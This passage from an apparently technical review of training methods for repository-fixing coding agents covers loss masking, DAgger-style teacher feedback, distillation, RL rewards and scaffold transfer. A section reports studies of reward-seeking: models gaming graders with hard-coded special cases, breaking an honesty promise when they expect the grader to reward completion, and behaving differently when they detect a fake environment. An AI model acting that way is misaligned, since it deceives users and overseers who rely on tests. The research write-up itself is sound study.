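Developers also have to decide which trajectories to leave out altogether. *daVinci-Dev* and Meta's *CWM* both kept failed trajectories for mid-training. *CWM* did so to teach the model how environments respond, and a test report is just as accurate if the agent later fails the task.

The accuracy of the test report is a reason to train on a failed trajectory only if developers leave the observations unmasked. If they mask them, the model learns only what the failing agent did. SWE-ZERO's unfiltered trajectories were still useful in SFT, but neither Meta nor *daVinci-Dev* tested the same mid-training with the failures removed.

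Filtering for success also removes the hardest tasks. *FailForge* (2026) found that after fine-tuning on successful runs alone, a 4B agent was more likely to test before editing and made fewer edits, but it was no better at choosing the right files. Adding training data from tasks the agent kept failing improved its choice of files, most of all on tasks it still didn't solve.

Even a successful trajectory may not be worth copying. Lauffer and colleagues found that agents sometimes passed the tests after long loops of repeated reading, because the task was easy enough to solve anyway. In the 32B experiment, their filter for identical calls and long series of file reads removed 45 trajectories, or 3.6%. The resolve rate was 40.0% with the filter and 36.4% without it. At 7B, the filter removed 8.5% of trajectories. The score on SWE-bench Lite was 17% with the filter and 11% without it, and the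 latter was lower than the model's score before training.

Lauffer and colleagues explain that a loop contains many nearly identical actions, so it has a large effect on training and the model learns to repeat itself. This fits the 7B result, since both student and teacher were prone to loops. It fits the 32B result less well. If the student's turns remained masked in this test, the loss would have excluded most of the repeated reading. The model trained without the filter also didn't get stuck more often. GPT-5 classified about 7% of its failures as unsubmitted runs that ended in a loop, compared with about 10% for the model trained with the filter. The filter may help for another reason, or part of the 3.6-point difference may be chance.

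A less drastic option is to keep the trajectory and mask only the repeated turns. *Let It Flow* (2025) masks redundant and very similar turns, as well as failed ones.

### What to choose at each stage

In mid-training, the evidence favours masking observations. In the only direct comparison at this stage, performance was much worse without the mask, and the two projects that trained models to predict observations never tested masking them. Developers who plan a long RL stage have some reason to try giving observations a small weight in the training loss. In mid-training, developers can also keep failed trajectories, especially if the model learns from the observations, but should remove those that are mostly loops.

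In SFT, masking observations is also a sensible default. Developers should mask failed tool calls but keep the error messages and corrections, and should not treat a failed test as a failed call. Masking the student's turns in mixed trajectories has the strongest support of any choice at this stage. Filtering out loops takes little compute and removes few examples, so it is worth doing even though it is unclear why it helps.

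In RL, the usual loss already excludes observations. Adding them to the loss with a weight of 0.01 to 0.05 looks most useful for models with little earlier training on agent trajectories. Failed rollouts should stay in, because the contrast with successful ones makes their actions less likely. Masking failed tool calls makes less sense here than in SFT, since it would also prevent the model from learning to avoid them.

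## Training on situations the model itself gets into

Loss masks and filters determine what a student learns from a trajectory, but they can't add situations that the trajectory doesn't contain. To cover more situations, developers can let the student make its own mistakes and then get feedback from the teacher or a set of tests.

### How DAgger works

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, who derived the bounds on compounding errors, proposed DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") as a way to collect this feedback. It works in rounds:

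1. The teacher carries out some tasks, and the student trains on the trajectories as in SFT.
2. The student attempts tasks itself. The environment carries out its actions, including the wrong ones.
3. For every situation the student reached, the teacher gives the action it would have taken. The environment does not carry out this action.
4. The teacher's answers join the dataset, which keeps the examples from all earlier rounds.
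5. The student trains on the whole dataset, and the next round starts at step 2.

The teacher can also take some of the actions in step 2. Li and colleagues write this as

```
μ_i = β_i · π_teacher + (1 − β_i) · π_student       (who acts in round i)
D_{i+1} = D_i ∪ { (s, a_teacher) : s reached by μ_i }  (what joins the data)
```

In round `i`, the teacher acts with probability `β_i` and the student acts otherwise. Developers usually start with `β` near 1 and lower it towards 0, so more and more of the situations come from the student's actions. The label for a situation `s` is always the teacher's action.

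The table shows a possible round for the shop's bug.

| Turn | Student's action, which the environment carries out | Teacher's answer, which joins the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search("per_page")` | `search("per_page")` |
| 2 | `read("shop/views.py")` | `read("shop/pagination.py")` |
| 3 | A wrong edit to `shop/views.py` | `read("shop/pagination.py")` |
| 4 | `run_tests()`, which returns an error in `shop/views.py` | `run_tests()` |
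| 5 | A further edit to `shop/views.py` | Undo the edit from turn 3 |

The answer at turn 5 is the most valuable, because ordinary teacher trajectories don't contain this broken file and its error message. DAgger also lowers the student's error rate in the situations the student itself gets into, so the worst-case loss grows in proportion to the task's length instead of the square of that length.

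The guarantee depends on a teacher that knows what to do in every situation the student can reach. DAgger is also awkward to use with repository agents. The teacher has to read the whole history and suggest an action at every turn. Lauffer and colleagues point out that nobody can check a suggested action by running the tests, because the run continues from the student's action instead.

### A teacher that takes over partway

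Lauffer and colleagues avoid the problem with tests by letting the teacher finish the task. The student starts each rollout, and at a random turn between 0 and 30 the scaffold replaces it with the teacher. The teacher gets the history rewritten in its own tool format but isn't told that another model wrote the earlier turns. Since the rollout ends with a complete fix, they can run the tests on it. They train only on successful trajectories, with the student's turns masked.

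When the teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, took over from the 32B student partway, 62.3% of the rollouts succeeded, compared with 36% when the student worked alone. The table compares the resulting data with trajectories the teacher wrote from start to finish.

| Further training data | Trajectories | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31.2% |
| Teacher only | 3,000 | 36.0% |
| 961 with a switch, 961 teacher only | 1,922 | 39.0% |
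| 961 with a switch, 2,000 teacher only | 2,961 | 40.0% |

The student solved 20 more tasks after training on the mixed set than after training on the teacher-only set, although the sets had almost the same number of trajectories. It also trained on fewer turns in each switched trajectory, so the gain doesn't come from more teacher text. However, the student had already trained on 2,000 complete teacher trajectories before the experiment, so it may have had little left to learn from more of them. In that case, part of the gain would come from variety rather than practice in recovering from mistakes.

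The 7B experiment used a weaker teacher and also mixed in 1,000 of the original Claude trajectories. The student solved 20.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, about 14% more tasks than when it was trained on ordinary teacher trajectories.

If recovery from drift were the main benefit, later switches should help more, because the student has had more time to go off course. Lauffer and colleagues tested this with three sets of 372 switched trajectories, each combined with 372 ordinary ones. The student scored 31.0% after training on switches at turns 0 to 6, 32.4% for turns 7 to 15, and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30. Scores rose with later switches, as expected, but the highest and lowest differ by eight tasks out of 500, and all three are close to the student's starting score of 31.2%.

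The method covers less of the student's behaviour than DAgger does. Just after the teacher takes over, the history consists entirely of the student's own turns. A few turns later, the teacher has often corrected the student's mistakes, and the situations resemble the teacher's own trajectories again. DAgger's guarantee therefore doesn't apply. Lauffer and colleagues also collected the data without updating the student during collection, so the mistakes in the data become less typical of the student as training changes it. They suggest collecting new trajectories in several rounds.

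### Taking turns

Li and colleagues stay closer to DAgger. At each turn, they choose at random whether the student or the teacher acts, and the teacher provides a label either way. They trained students with 4 and 8 billion parameters for five rounds of 512 tasks each, using the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B as the teacher. The teacher took 100% of the turns in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in each of the other three.

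They also tested a version in which the student takes up to 40 turns and the teacher then finishes the task. Unlike in the method of Lauffer and colleagues, the teacher also labels the situations from the student's turns. The table compares both versions with other training methods. All the training tasks came from SWE-Gym, a collection of software tasks with executable tests. The students were tested on 100 SWE-Gym tasks that they had not trained on.

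| Training | 4B, SWE-Gym | 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 8B, SWE-Gym | 8B, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 11.2% | 2% | 7.7% |
| RL from test results | 8% | 11.6% | 4% | 8.2% |
| SFT on successful teacher trajectories | 15% | 22.9% | 12% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 16% | 23.4% | 16% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 16% | 24.5% | 17% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher take turns | 17% | 27.3% | 19% | 29.8% |

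Taking turns gave the best result in every column. On SWE-bench Verified, the 8B student solved about 30 more tasks than after SFT and about 17 more than after on-policy distillation. A score near 30% on 466 tasks has a standard error of about two points, so the advantage over SFT is fairly clear, but the smaller differences are less certain.

It is less clear that the situations the student gets itself into account for the advantage. The student took only 28% of the turns on average over the five rounds. Even in the last rounds, when it took each turn with probability 0.4, the chance that it would act five times in a row from a given turn was about 1%. A loop like the student's 29 unproductive turns in the yamllint run would practically never occur. The version in which the student starts gives the student much longer stretches to go wrong, yet that version scored 2.5 to 2.8 points lower.

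The amount of data may also matter. SFT used only the 684 trajectories in which the teacher solved the task, about 29% of the 2,338 training tasks. The method in which the student and teacher take turns collected up to 2,560 trajectories and kept every one that ended in a valid submission, whether or not the fix was correct. With equal numbers of training samples, the 4B student solved 26 of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks after taking turns with the teacher and 19 after SFT, but the SFT samples still came from those 684 trajectories. A better control would run all five rounds with the teacher taking every turn, so that only the source of the situations differed.

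### Situations, labels and weights

Li and colleagues describe all these methods with one formula:

```
maximise  E[ w(s, a) · log π(a | s) ]
```

The student `π` is in a situation `s`, meaning the task and the history so far. Training makes an action `a` more likely if its weight `w` is positive and less likely if `w` is negative. The methods differ in where the situations and actions come from and how they set the weights. The row for Lauffer and colleagues describes their method in the same terms, and the row on the student's successes describes another of their experiments.

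| Method | Situations | Actions to learn from | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Teacher's | Teacher's | 1 |
| Lauffer and colleagues | After the teacher takes over from the student | Teacher's | 1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0 |
| Student and teacher take turns | Mixed | Teacher's | 1 |
| On-policy distillation | Student's | Student's | How much more likely the teacher finds the action |
| RL from test results | Student's | Student's | How much better the result was than expected |
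| SFT on the student's own successes | Student's | Student's | 1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0 |

SFT on the student's own successes made the 32B student of Lauffer and colleagues much worse, even though the data came from situations the student itself got into and so had no covariate shift when it was collected. This kind of SFT gives every action in a successful run the same positive weight, including pointless reading and edits the student later undid, and it never gives an action a negative weight. RL also learns from the student's own actions, but it can make unsuccessful ones less likely and collects new rollouts as the student changes. The weights seem to matter as much as the situations, although this single failure doesn't prove that the weights caused it.

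### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student carries out the whole task and the teacher evaluates each token the student wrote. The weight of a token is

```
w = log( p_teacher / p_student )
```

Suppose the student edits `shop/views.py`, an action to which it gave a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave 0.05. The weight is log 0.1, about −2.3, so training makes the edit less likely. If the student instead opens `shop/pagination.py`, to which it gave a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gave 0.6, the weight is log 3, about 1.1, so training makes that action more likely. On average over the student's choices, these updates reduce the reverse KL divergence, which Li and colleagues also used to track drift.

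The method gives feedback on every token in situations the student reaches, and it needs only one rollout per task. Unlike DAgger, it requires the teacher's probabilities, which makers of closed models such as Gemini and GPT do not provide in the form needed. Lauffer and colleagues could use Claude as a teacher because their method needs only the text of the teacher's actions.

A weak student gains little at first because its early rollouts contain few useful situations. The untrained 4B model often submitted nothing, and Li and colleagues excluded these runs from the training data. In the remaining runs, the teacher often had to comment on an attempt that had already gone wrong. After about 3,000 training samples, the distilled student solved 13 of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, while the student that took turns with the teacher solved 20.

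This comparison is somewhat unfair to on-policy distillation. When student and teacher took turns, the teacher took every action in the first round, so the student learned the basics before it had to act. The distilled student started without this preparation. Developers can easily provide it by running SFT first, which might remove much of the difference.

### Reinforcement learning from test results

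RL takes its reward from tests rather than a teacher, so the student can in principle become better than any model available to teach it. As in on-policy distillation, the student always trains on situations it got into itself. But a run of 50 turns may produce a single reward, which doesn't show which turn was responsible for the result.

Li and colleagues used a common method called GRPO, which has the student attempt each task several times and compares the rewards. The weight, or advantage, of a rollout is

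```
A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group
```

Each group had eight rollouts. If one succeeds and seven fail, the success gets a weight of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all eight get the same reward, the student learns nothing from that group. The table shows how often this happens if every rollout has the same chance of success.

| Chance of success per rollout | Groups with no difference in reward |
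|---|---|
| 2% | 85% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 1% |

The untrained 8B model solved 2% of the held-out SWE-Gym tasks and the 4B model solved 5%, so most groups would be useless if tasks were chosen randomly. To reduce this problem, Li and colleagues trained on a subset of 293 moderately difficult tasks. Even so, RL raised each model's SWE-bench Verified score by only about two tasks.

RL was at a disadvantage in this comparison, so the result doesn't show that it is a poor method for repository agents. The other methods could use 2,338 tasks, about eight times as many as RL had, and RL started from a model that could barely do the work. RL generated about 7,000 rollouts over three passes through its tasks, far more than the 2,560 in the mixed method, but more rollouts of the same few tasks don't make up for a narrow range of tasks or a weak starting model. The much stronger 32B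 agent in *SWE-World*, for example, improved under RL even with imperfect predicted rewards.

### Larger training runs

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from Kuaishou's KwaiKAT team, describes a larger project that combines these methods. Training used more than 100,000 executable environments in 12 programming languages. The team trained separate expert models for five areas, including software engineering, terminal use and web development. It then combined their skills in one student model through on-policy distillation, in which each expert evaluated the student's rollouts in its own area.

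The distillation became unstable on long tasks. As the student's history grew, it became less like the teacher's training data, so the teacher's probabilities became unreliable. Covariate shift can therefore affect the teacher as well as the student. DAgger's labels could have the same problem, since a teacher may choose poor actions in situations it would never have got into.

KwaiKAT made two changes to deal with this. It first ran SFT on the experts' trajectories, so that the student would stay closer to its teachers. During distillation, it also compared the most likely next tokens according to each model:

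```
ρ = tokens in both top-k lists / k
```

If `k` is 10 and the two lists have seven tokens in common, `ρ` is 0.7. Tokens with a low `ρ` get little or no weight. If `ρ` stays below a threshold for a set number of tokens in a row, training skips the rest of the trajectory. This makes training more stable, but it also removes the situations where student and teacher differ most, which may include some where the student most needs help.

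For RL, KwaiKAT used PPO instead of comparing groups of rollouts. PPO trains a second model, the critic, to estimate the reward that will follow from each situation. An action gets a positive weight if the outcome is better than the critic predicted, so different turns in one rollout can have different weights. During training, the critic also receives the test results and the later part of the rollout as input. The agent never receives this information, and the developers discard the critic after training.

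Failed rollouts could earn partial rewards for steps such as finding the right files. If the shop's agent submitted the `+ 1` edit, it would get some credit for opening `shop/pagination.py`. This helps with tasks where every attempt fails, but it also rewards something other than a correct fix.

Many early training problems came from the containers rather than the learning method. About 16% of sampled rollouts contained at least one environment fault. In the worst cases, a single fault left the observations empty for about 40 steps. Wrong environment variables also reversed the test verdict on 6% to 7% of samples.

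Errors of this size are most harmful when success is rare. Suppose an agent solves 5% of its tasks and 6.5% of verdicts are reversed at random. Then 4.7% of all rollouts are correct and rewarded, while 6.2% are wrong but still rewarded, so more than half of the rewarded rollouts are failures. After KwaiKAT reduced the overall error rate from about 16% to below 2%, training collapsed roughly a tenth as often.

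Even the record of the student's own actions can be slightly wrong. Many systems store a rollout as text and later tokenize it again, which doesn't always produce the tokens the model originally wrote. In rollouts of about 200 turns, KwaiKAT found such differences in around 40% of samples and solved the problem by storing the original tokens.

The finished model scored 65.2% on SWE-bench Pro, second among the five models compared, behind Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.2%. This shows that developers can use distillation and RL together at production scale, but not how much either contributed, because KwaiKAT reports no version of the model without them.

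### When the model learns to please the grader

RL trains a model on situations it gets into itself, but those situations still differ from real use. Every training task comes with a grader, the program that runs the tests and assigns the reward. A user who asks for a bug fix usually has no grader, and wants the code to be correct even where no test will check it.

Suppose the training tests for the shop's bug cover only the cases of 10 and 11 products. An agent could fix the formula, or it could add a special case that returns 3 for 11 products. Both earn a reward of 1. Even if the agent always writes the proper fix, the reward doesn't show whether it does so because the user wants working code or because the grader is likely to check for it. These two motives lead to different behavior only when what the user wants conflicts with what the grader is likely to check.

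Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI created such conflicts artificially in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what a grader rewards guide its behaviour. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an RL run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

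They first made two copies of each version and trained each copy on about 20 million tokens of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what the grader rewards and what users prefer, not how AI models behave, so the model can't copy a described behaviour. If the copies then write code in the style rewarded by the grader in their own documents, they are following the grader rather than the users.

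Giving the model only the grader's preference would not be enough, because it might assume that users want the same thing. If the preferences are stated in the prompt, a capable model may recognise the test and choose the answer it thinks the researchers want. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please.

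Across 14 coding tests, the o3 versions followed the grader's supposed style more strongly as RL went on. Their choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. If the models had only become more responsive to the documents in general, the increase would have been similar in both cases.

In another test, with more serious consequences than a choice of coding style, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise. The last column gives the difference in log-odds, `log(p / (1 − p))`, which Højmark and colleagues use for coding style because percentages can't move much near 0% or 100%.

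| Stage of RL | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version was honest mostly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a coding agent, this could mean that good behaviour in tests depends on the model expecting to be scored. Adding more training tasks may not help, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards gets the same reward as one that shares the developers' aims.

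These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results don't describe the model that OpenAI released. The trend also varied between coding tests, and all versions came from a single RL run. The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL. The attempt did not reproduce the effect. RL therefore doesn't always produce measurable reward-seeking, but the two models differ in too many ways to tell why the results differed.

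The kind of RL may matter more than whether a developer uses RL at all. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests and found an average shift of 86 percentage points in favour of the grader, compared with 33 for the original model. Sound tests and clean containers therefore make rewards more accurate and also give a model fewer chances to earn a reward by cheating.

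However, *Physics of RL*, a post about a simple mathematical model of training, proposes that RL on more diverse tasks makes reward-seeking more likely. A habit such as rounding up page counts helps with only a few tasks, while working out what the grader checks can help with all of them. As the tasks become more varied, training reinforces each narrow habit less but still reinforces reward-seeking on every task. In the mathematical model, reward-seeking becomes dominant if the tasks are diverse enough, even if it was very rare at the start.

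That is a hypothesis from a toy model, but it matters for repository agents because variety is also a standard remedy for the mismatch between training and use. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing which pressures in RL make a trait more or less common. Developers could use it to check whether an agent trained on a new set of environments is learning to solve a wider range of problems or to look for the grader in each of them.

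Distillation and DAgger don't reward the student for passing tests, so they create less direct pressure to write code for the grader. But the student learns to act like its teacher, and many teachers have gone through long RL training. If a teacher writes code mainly to satisfy hidden tests, the student could learn to do the same from the teacher's labels.

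## Matching the tools and prompts used in deployment

A student that trains on its own attempts learns from its mistakes, but only as they appear in the scaffold that ran those attempts. Another scaffold may give its tools different names, expect edits in a different format, cut long outputs or summarise old turns. The student then has to read and write different text, even when the bug and the correct fix are the same.

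KwaiKAT reports that a model can overfit to a scaffold's call format, arrangement of the context, or control flow. In a new scaffold, the model may write calls that the software can't parse or lose track of a history in an unfamiliar order. It may also stop checking its work, because the training scaffold always prompted those checks.

### The same edit in two scaffolds

Step 6 of the worked example replaces the `+ 1` expression with the correct one. A scaffold with its own editing tool might expect a call in JSON, a common format for structured data:

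```json
{"tool": "edit",
 "path": "shop/pagination.py",
 "old": "total // per_page + 1",
 "new": "(total + per_page - 1) // per_page"}
```

In a scaffold that offers only a Linux shell, the agent could use the text-replacement program `sed`:

```
sed -i 's|total // per_page + 1|(total + per_page - 1) // per_page|' shop/pagination.py
```

Both produce the same file. But a model trained only in the first scaffold might write the JSON call in the second, where it isn't a valid command. The bug would remain even though the model had worked out the right expression. A model that does switch to `sed` can still make new mistakes. If it separates the old text from the new with slashes, as most `sed` commands do, the `//` in the code would end the old text too early and cause an error.

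The observations differ as well.

| What happened | Editing tool returns | `sed` returns |
|---|---|---|
| Old text found and replaced | "File saved" | Nothing |
| Old text not in the file | "Text not found" | Nothing |

A model that has learned to wait for an error message would mistake a `sed` command that failed silently for a successful one. It has to display the file or run the tests to find out whether the edit worked.

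Scaffolds normally define their tools at the start of the context, so a capable model could read the definitions and adapt. But if every training trajectory uses the same format, the model can predict the tool calls without using the definitions. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that training software often joins documents and cuts the result into pieces of equal length, so the later part of a long trajectory can lose its tool definitions. The team used a packing method that mostly avoids such cuts.

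### How well training transfers between scaffolds

Cao and colleagues tested transfer while developing Qwen3-Coder-Next, Alibaba's open coding model. They used one teacher model to produce trajectories in six scaffolds, including SWE-agent, OpenHands and Claude Code, then varied the amount of mid-training data and measured performance on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. More data consistently improved results within the same scaffold, but the benefit carried over only weakly to other scaffolds. Training on OpenHands trajectories transferred poorly to SWE-agent, while training on SWE-agent trajectories transferred moderately well to OpenHands. The text of their report gives no percentages for these differences, which they attribute to OpenHands being highly specialised for software engineering.

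They also tested whether models could write correctly formatted tool calls for five coding tools. GLM-4.7 scored 100% on one format and 0% on another, and GPT-5.2 ranged from 14.0% to 84.0%. Both models are good at coding, so these failures are weak evidence about whether they could have fixed the bug. Qwen3-Coder-Next, which had trained on many formats, ranged from 83.0% to 98.0%.

In NVIDIA's mid-training experiment, Singhal and colleagues gave three versions of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning identical SFT, then tested them on whole tasks from SWE-bench Verified in six scaffolds.

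| Scaffold | No mid-training | Natural data only | Natural data and trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 59.7% | 60.5% | 63.5% |
| OpenCode | 52.0% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Claude Code | 46.0% | 50.7% | 60.9% |
| Pi | 45.7% | 48.8% | 59.9% |
| Hermes | 43.3% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Codex | 42.1% | 45.9% | 61.1% |
| Mean | 48.1% | 49.9% | 59.8% |

The full mixture added 19.0 points in Codex but only 3.8 in OpenHands, where the model was already strongest, so testing in OpenHands alone would have missed most of the benefit. Apart from Hermes, the scores in the last column are within 3.6 points of each other.

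The trajectories came from more than ten scaffolds. Singhal and colleagues point out that they did not train a version on trajectories from a single scaffold, so they can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of adding trajectories at all. Doing so would require training a version on the same number of trajectories, all from OpenHands.

Some models are less affected by a change of scaffold. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that the choice of scaffold changed the pass rates of two recent models by at most 8 points. It also found a 40-fold difference in token cost, so a model can solve nearly as many tasks in another scaffold but be far more expensive to run.

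### Whether planning habits explain the difference

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) propose in *DCAS* that planning is a large part of the problem. Claude Code and OpenCode have a separate planning phase, OpenHands spreads planning over the whole run, and mini-swe-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines, has no planning phase and offers only a shell. A model trained in one scaffold might learn that scaffold's way of deciding when to stop exploring, dividing up the work and responding to failures.

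They built software that connects a scaffold to a model it wasn't designed for, and compared models on SWE-bench Verified. The two Qwen models in the table are the starting points for the fine-tuned models listed below them.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
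| SERA | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the divergence, because the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold is wider after fine-tuning. The gap is wider in percentage points, but not as a share of the model's score: Qwen3-32B lost 72% of its score between OpenHands and mini-swe-agent before fine-tuning, whereas SERA lost 51% between its best and worst scaffolds. The fine-tuned models also did better than their starting models in every scaffold, with one exception, though they improved more in some scaffolds than in others.

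The exception is SWE-Lego in OpenCode. Most of its trajectories contained no usable action because OpenCode couldn't parse the model's tool calls, a problem unrelated to planning. SERA and Nex-N1 had a different technical problem in Claude Code. They were trained with contexts of at most 32,768 tokens, which conflicted with Claude Code's fixed limit of 32,000 output tokens, so their requests failed until the researchers extended the models' context.

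To test planning itself, Thangarajah and colleagues ran Qwen3-Coder-30B in Claude Code with and without plans. The model solved 42.8% of tasks without a plan, 48.2% with its own plan and 57.8% with a plan from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 15-point gain from Sonnet's plans shows that a good plan is valuable, but not that the model lacked Claude Code's planning habits. The planner could explore the repository for up to 500 turns, so its plan could include a diagnosis. In the shop example, a plan to make `page_count` round up would already contain the diagnosis, which is most of the work of fixing the bug.

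They then fine-tuned the model on successful Claude Code trajectories for 576 tasks, in which GLM-4.7 first made a plan and then followed it.

| Test scaffold | No plan, before | No plan, after | Own plan, before | Own plan, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42.8% | 52.8% | 48.2% | 55.8% |
| OpenCode | 46.0% | 47.6% | 47.4% | 49.4% |
| mini-swe-agent | 35.4% | 39.2% | 37.2% | 42.4% |

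The model improved in all three scaffolds, but much less in the two it hadn't trained in. If the model had mainly learned planning habits, one would expect more transfer to OpenCode, which has a planning phase like Claude Code's, than to mini-swe-agent. The opposite happened, although a gain of 1.6 points is only eight tasks.

A version trained on the planning phase alone reached 53.8% in Claude Code without a plan. Thangarajah and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had learned the scaffold's way of working. But the planning examples average about 25 model turns per task, and many of those turns presumably involved searching and reading files with Claude Code's tools. The model could have improved by learning to use those tools or find the right code. The researchers acknowledge that they did not isolate planning from tool formats, parsers and context handling, and had no control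 trained only on the execution phase. Planning habits may well contribute to the gap between scaffolds, but DCAS doesn't show how much.

### Training across many scaffolds

One remedy is to vary the scaffold during training so that the model can't rely on any single interface. KwaiKAT randomly changed the tool names, arguments, output formats and prompts, but not what the tools did. For the shop's bug, `edit` might become `replace_text` in one rollout, with the arguments `before` and `after`. The tests for the fix stay the same, so one task can be used with many interfaces. KwaiKAT also added problems such as missing dependencies, commands that fail temporarily and shortened outputs, so that the model learned to keep investigating.

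For RL, KwaiKAT combined mini-swe-agent, which gives a simple and complete record of the work, with products such as Claude Code and Codex, which may compress or rearrange the history. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) argues against using such products for RL because their many built-in instructions steer the model and developers can't change one part of the scaffold without affecting others. MiMo's developers instead built variants of a minimal agent loop.

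KwaiKAT doesn't report results for a version of its model trained without randomisation. Its main benchmark comparisons also use Claude Code, one of the scaffolds used in training, so the scores don't show how well the model handles an unfamiliar scaffold.

Cao and colleagues collected 21 formats for defining and calling tools and trained models on different numbers of them, keeping the amount of data and the settings the same. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose with the number of formats. This is a better test of variety than NVIDIA's comparison because it separates variety from the amount of data, but it covers only variety in how tool definitions and calls are written.

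Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied more of the scaffold. They made three versions each of the system prompt, tool interface, observations, context management and workflow, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible scaffolds. Training on all of them would be wasteful, so they chose 18 in which every pair of versions from two different components appears equally often:

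```
number of scaffolds = λ · L² = 2 · 3² = 18
```

Here `L` is the number of versions per component and `λ` is how often each pair appears. For example, each tool interface appears exactly twice with each method of managing the context.

The researchers then tested the models in Claude Code, which they had not used in training. Averaged over three benchmarks, models trained on the 18 scaffolds scored 2.5 to 8.7 points higher than models trained on one, depending on model size and RL method. This is good evidence that training on varied scaffolds can help a model in a new one. The training tasks involved general work with files and tools, so the benefit may be larger or smaller for repository repair.

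Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results on repository repair in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*. They trained Qwen3-8B on 5,543 rollouts from four scaffolds. One version of the training compared each rollout's reward only with rewards for the same task in the same scaffold, while the other compared it with rewards from all four scaffolds.

| Rewards compared | Gain over SFT in the training scaffolds | Gain in a new scaffold |
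|---|---|---|
| Within each scaffold | 0.48 points | −0.03 points |
| Across scaffolds | 0.77 points | 0.13 points |

None of these changes is clearly different from zero. Average resolve rates varied far more by scaffold, from 2.14% in Aider to 9.27% in OpenHands.

The results of Bai and colleagues don't contradict those of Le and colleagues. Bai and colleagues had 13,500 tasks and collected new rollouts as the model changed, while Le and colleagues reused a fixed set of rollouts from 183 tasks. RL barely improved Le and colleagues' model even in the training scaffolds, so there was little improvement to transfer. They also didn't train a model with RL in a single scaffold, so their study can't show whether using four was better than using one.

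Simply mixing scaffolds may not be the best method either. Nex-N1 was trained on trajectories in several formats and still fell to 15.6% in mini-swe-agent. *Harness-S* (2026) uses related scaffolds to solve tasks that the model fails in its main scaffold, then trains the model to solve them in the main one. The resulting 4B model did better in Claude Code and OpenClaw than one trained on a fixed mixture of scaffolds, but it still scored lower in those two than in its main scaffold.

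### Training in a close copy of the product

Developers who know which scaffold their users will have can train the model in it. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, did this for its model Composer 2. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model's RL environments use the same tools and structure as the product. A separate copy of Cursor's production servers handles tools that need outside services, such as searching code by meaning. For evaluation, the company runs a fixed version of the actual product.

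Cursor deliberately keeps some differences between training and the product. It sometimes checks tool arguments more strictly in training, so that the model learns to write them precisely, or removes a tool to make the model easier to steer. Unintended differences are riskier. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes detect that an environment is fake, and that it then behaves differently than it does in production.

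Composer 2 started from the open model Kimi K2.5. In Cursor's scaffold, Kimi solved 65.1% of SWE-bench Multilingual and Composer 2 solved 73.7%. Kimi's developers had reported nearly the same score for Kimi, 73.0%, in their own test. On this benchmark, much of Cursor's training may therefore have served to recover performance that Kimi lost in an unfamiliar scaffold, although the two tests of Kimi may have differed in other ways. The improvement was clearer on Terminal-Bench, where Composer 2 scored 61.7%, compared with 47.3% for Kimi in Cursor's scaffold and 50.8% in its developers' test. Cursor does not report how Composer 2 performs in other companies' scaffolds, or how well the same training would have worked in a less faithful copy of the deployment environment.

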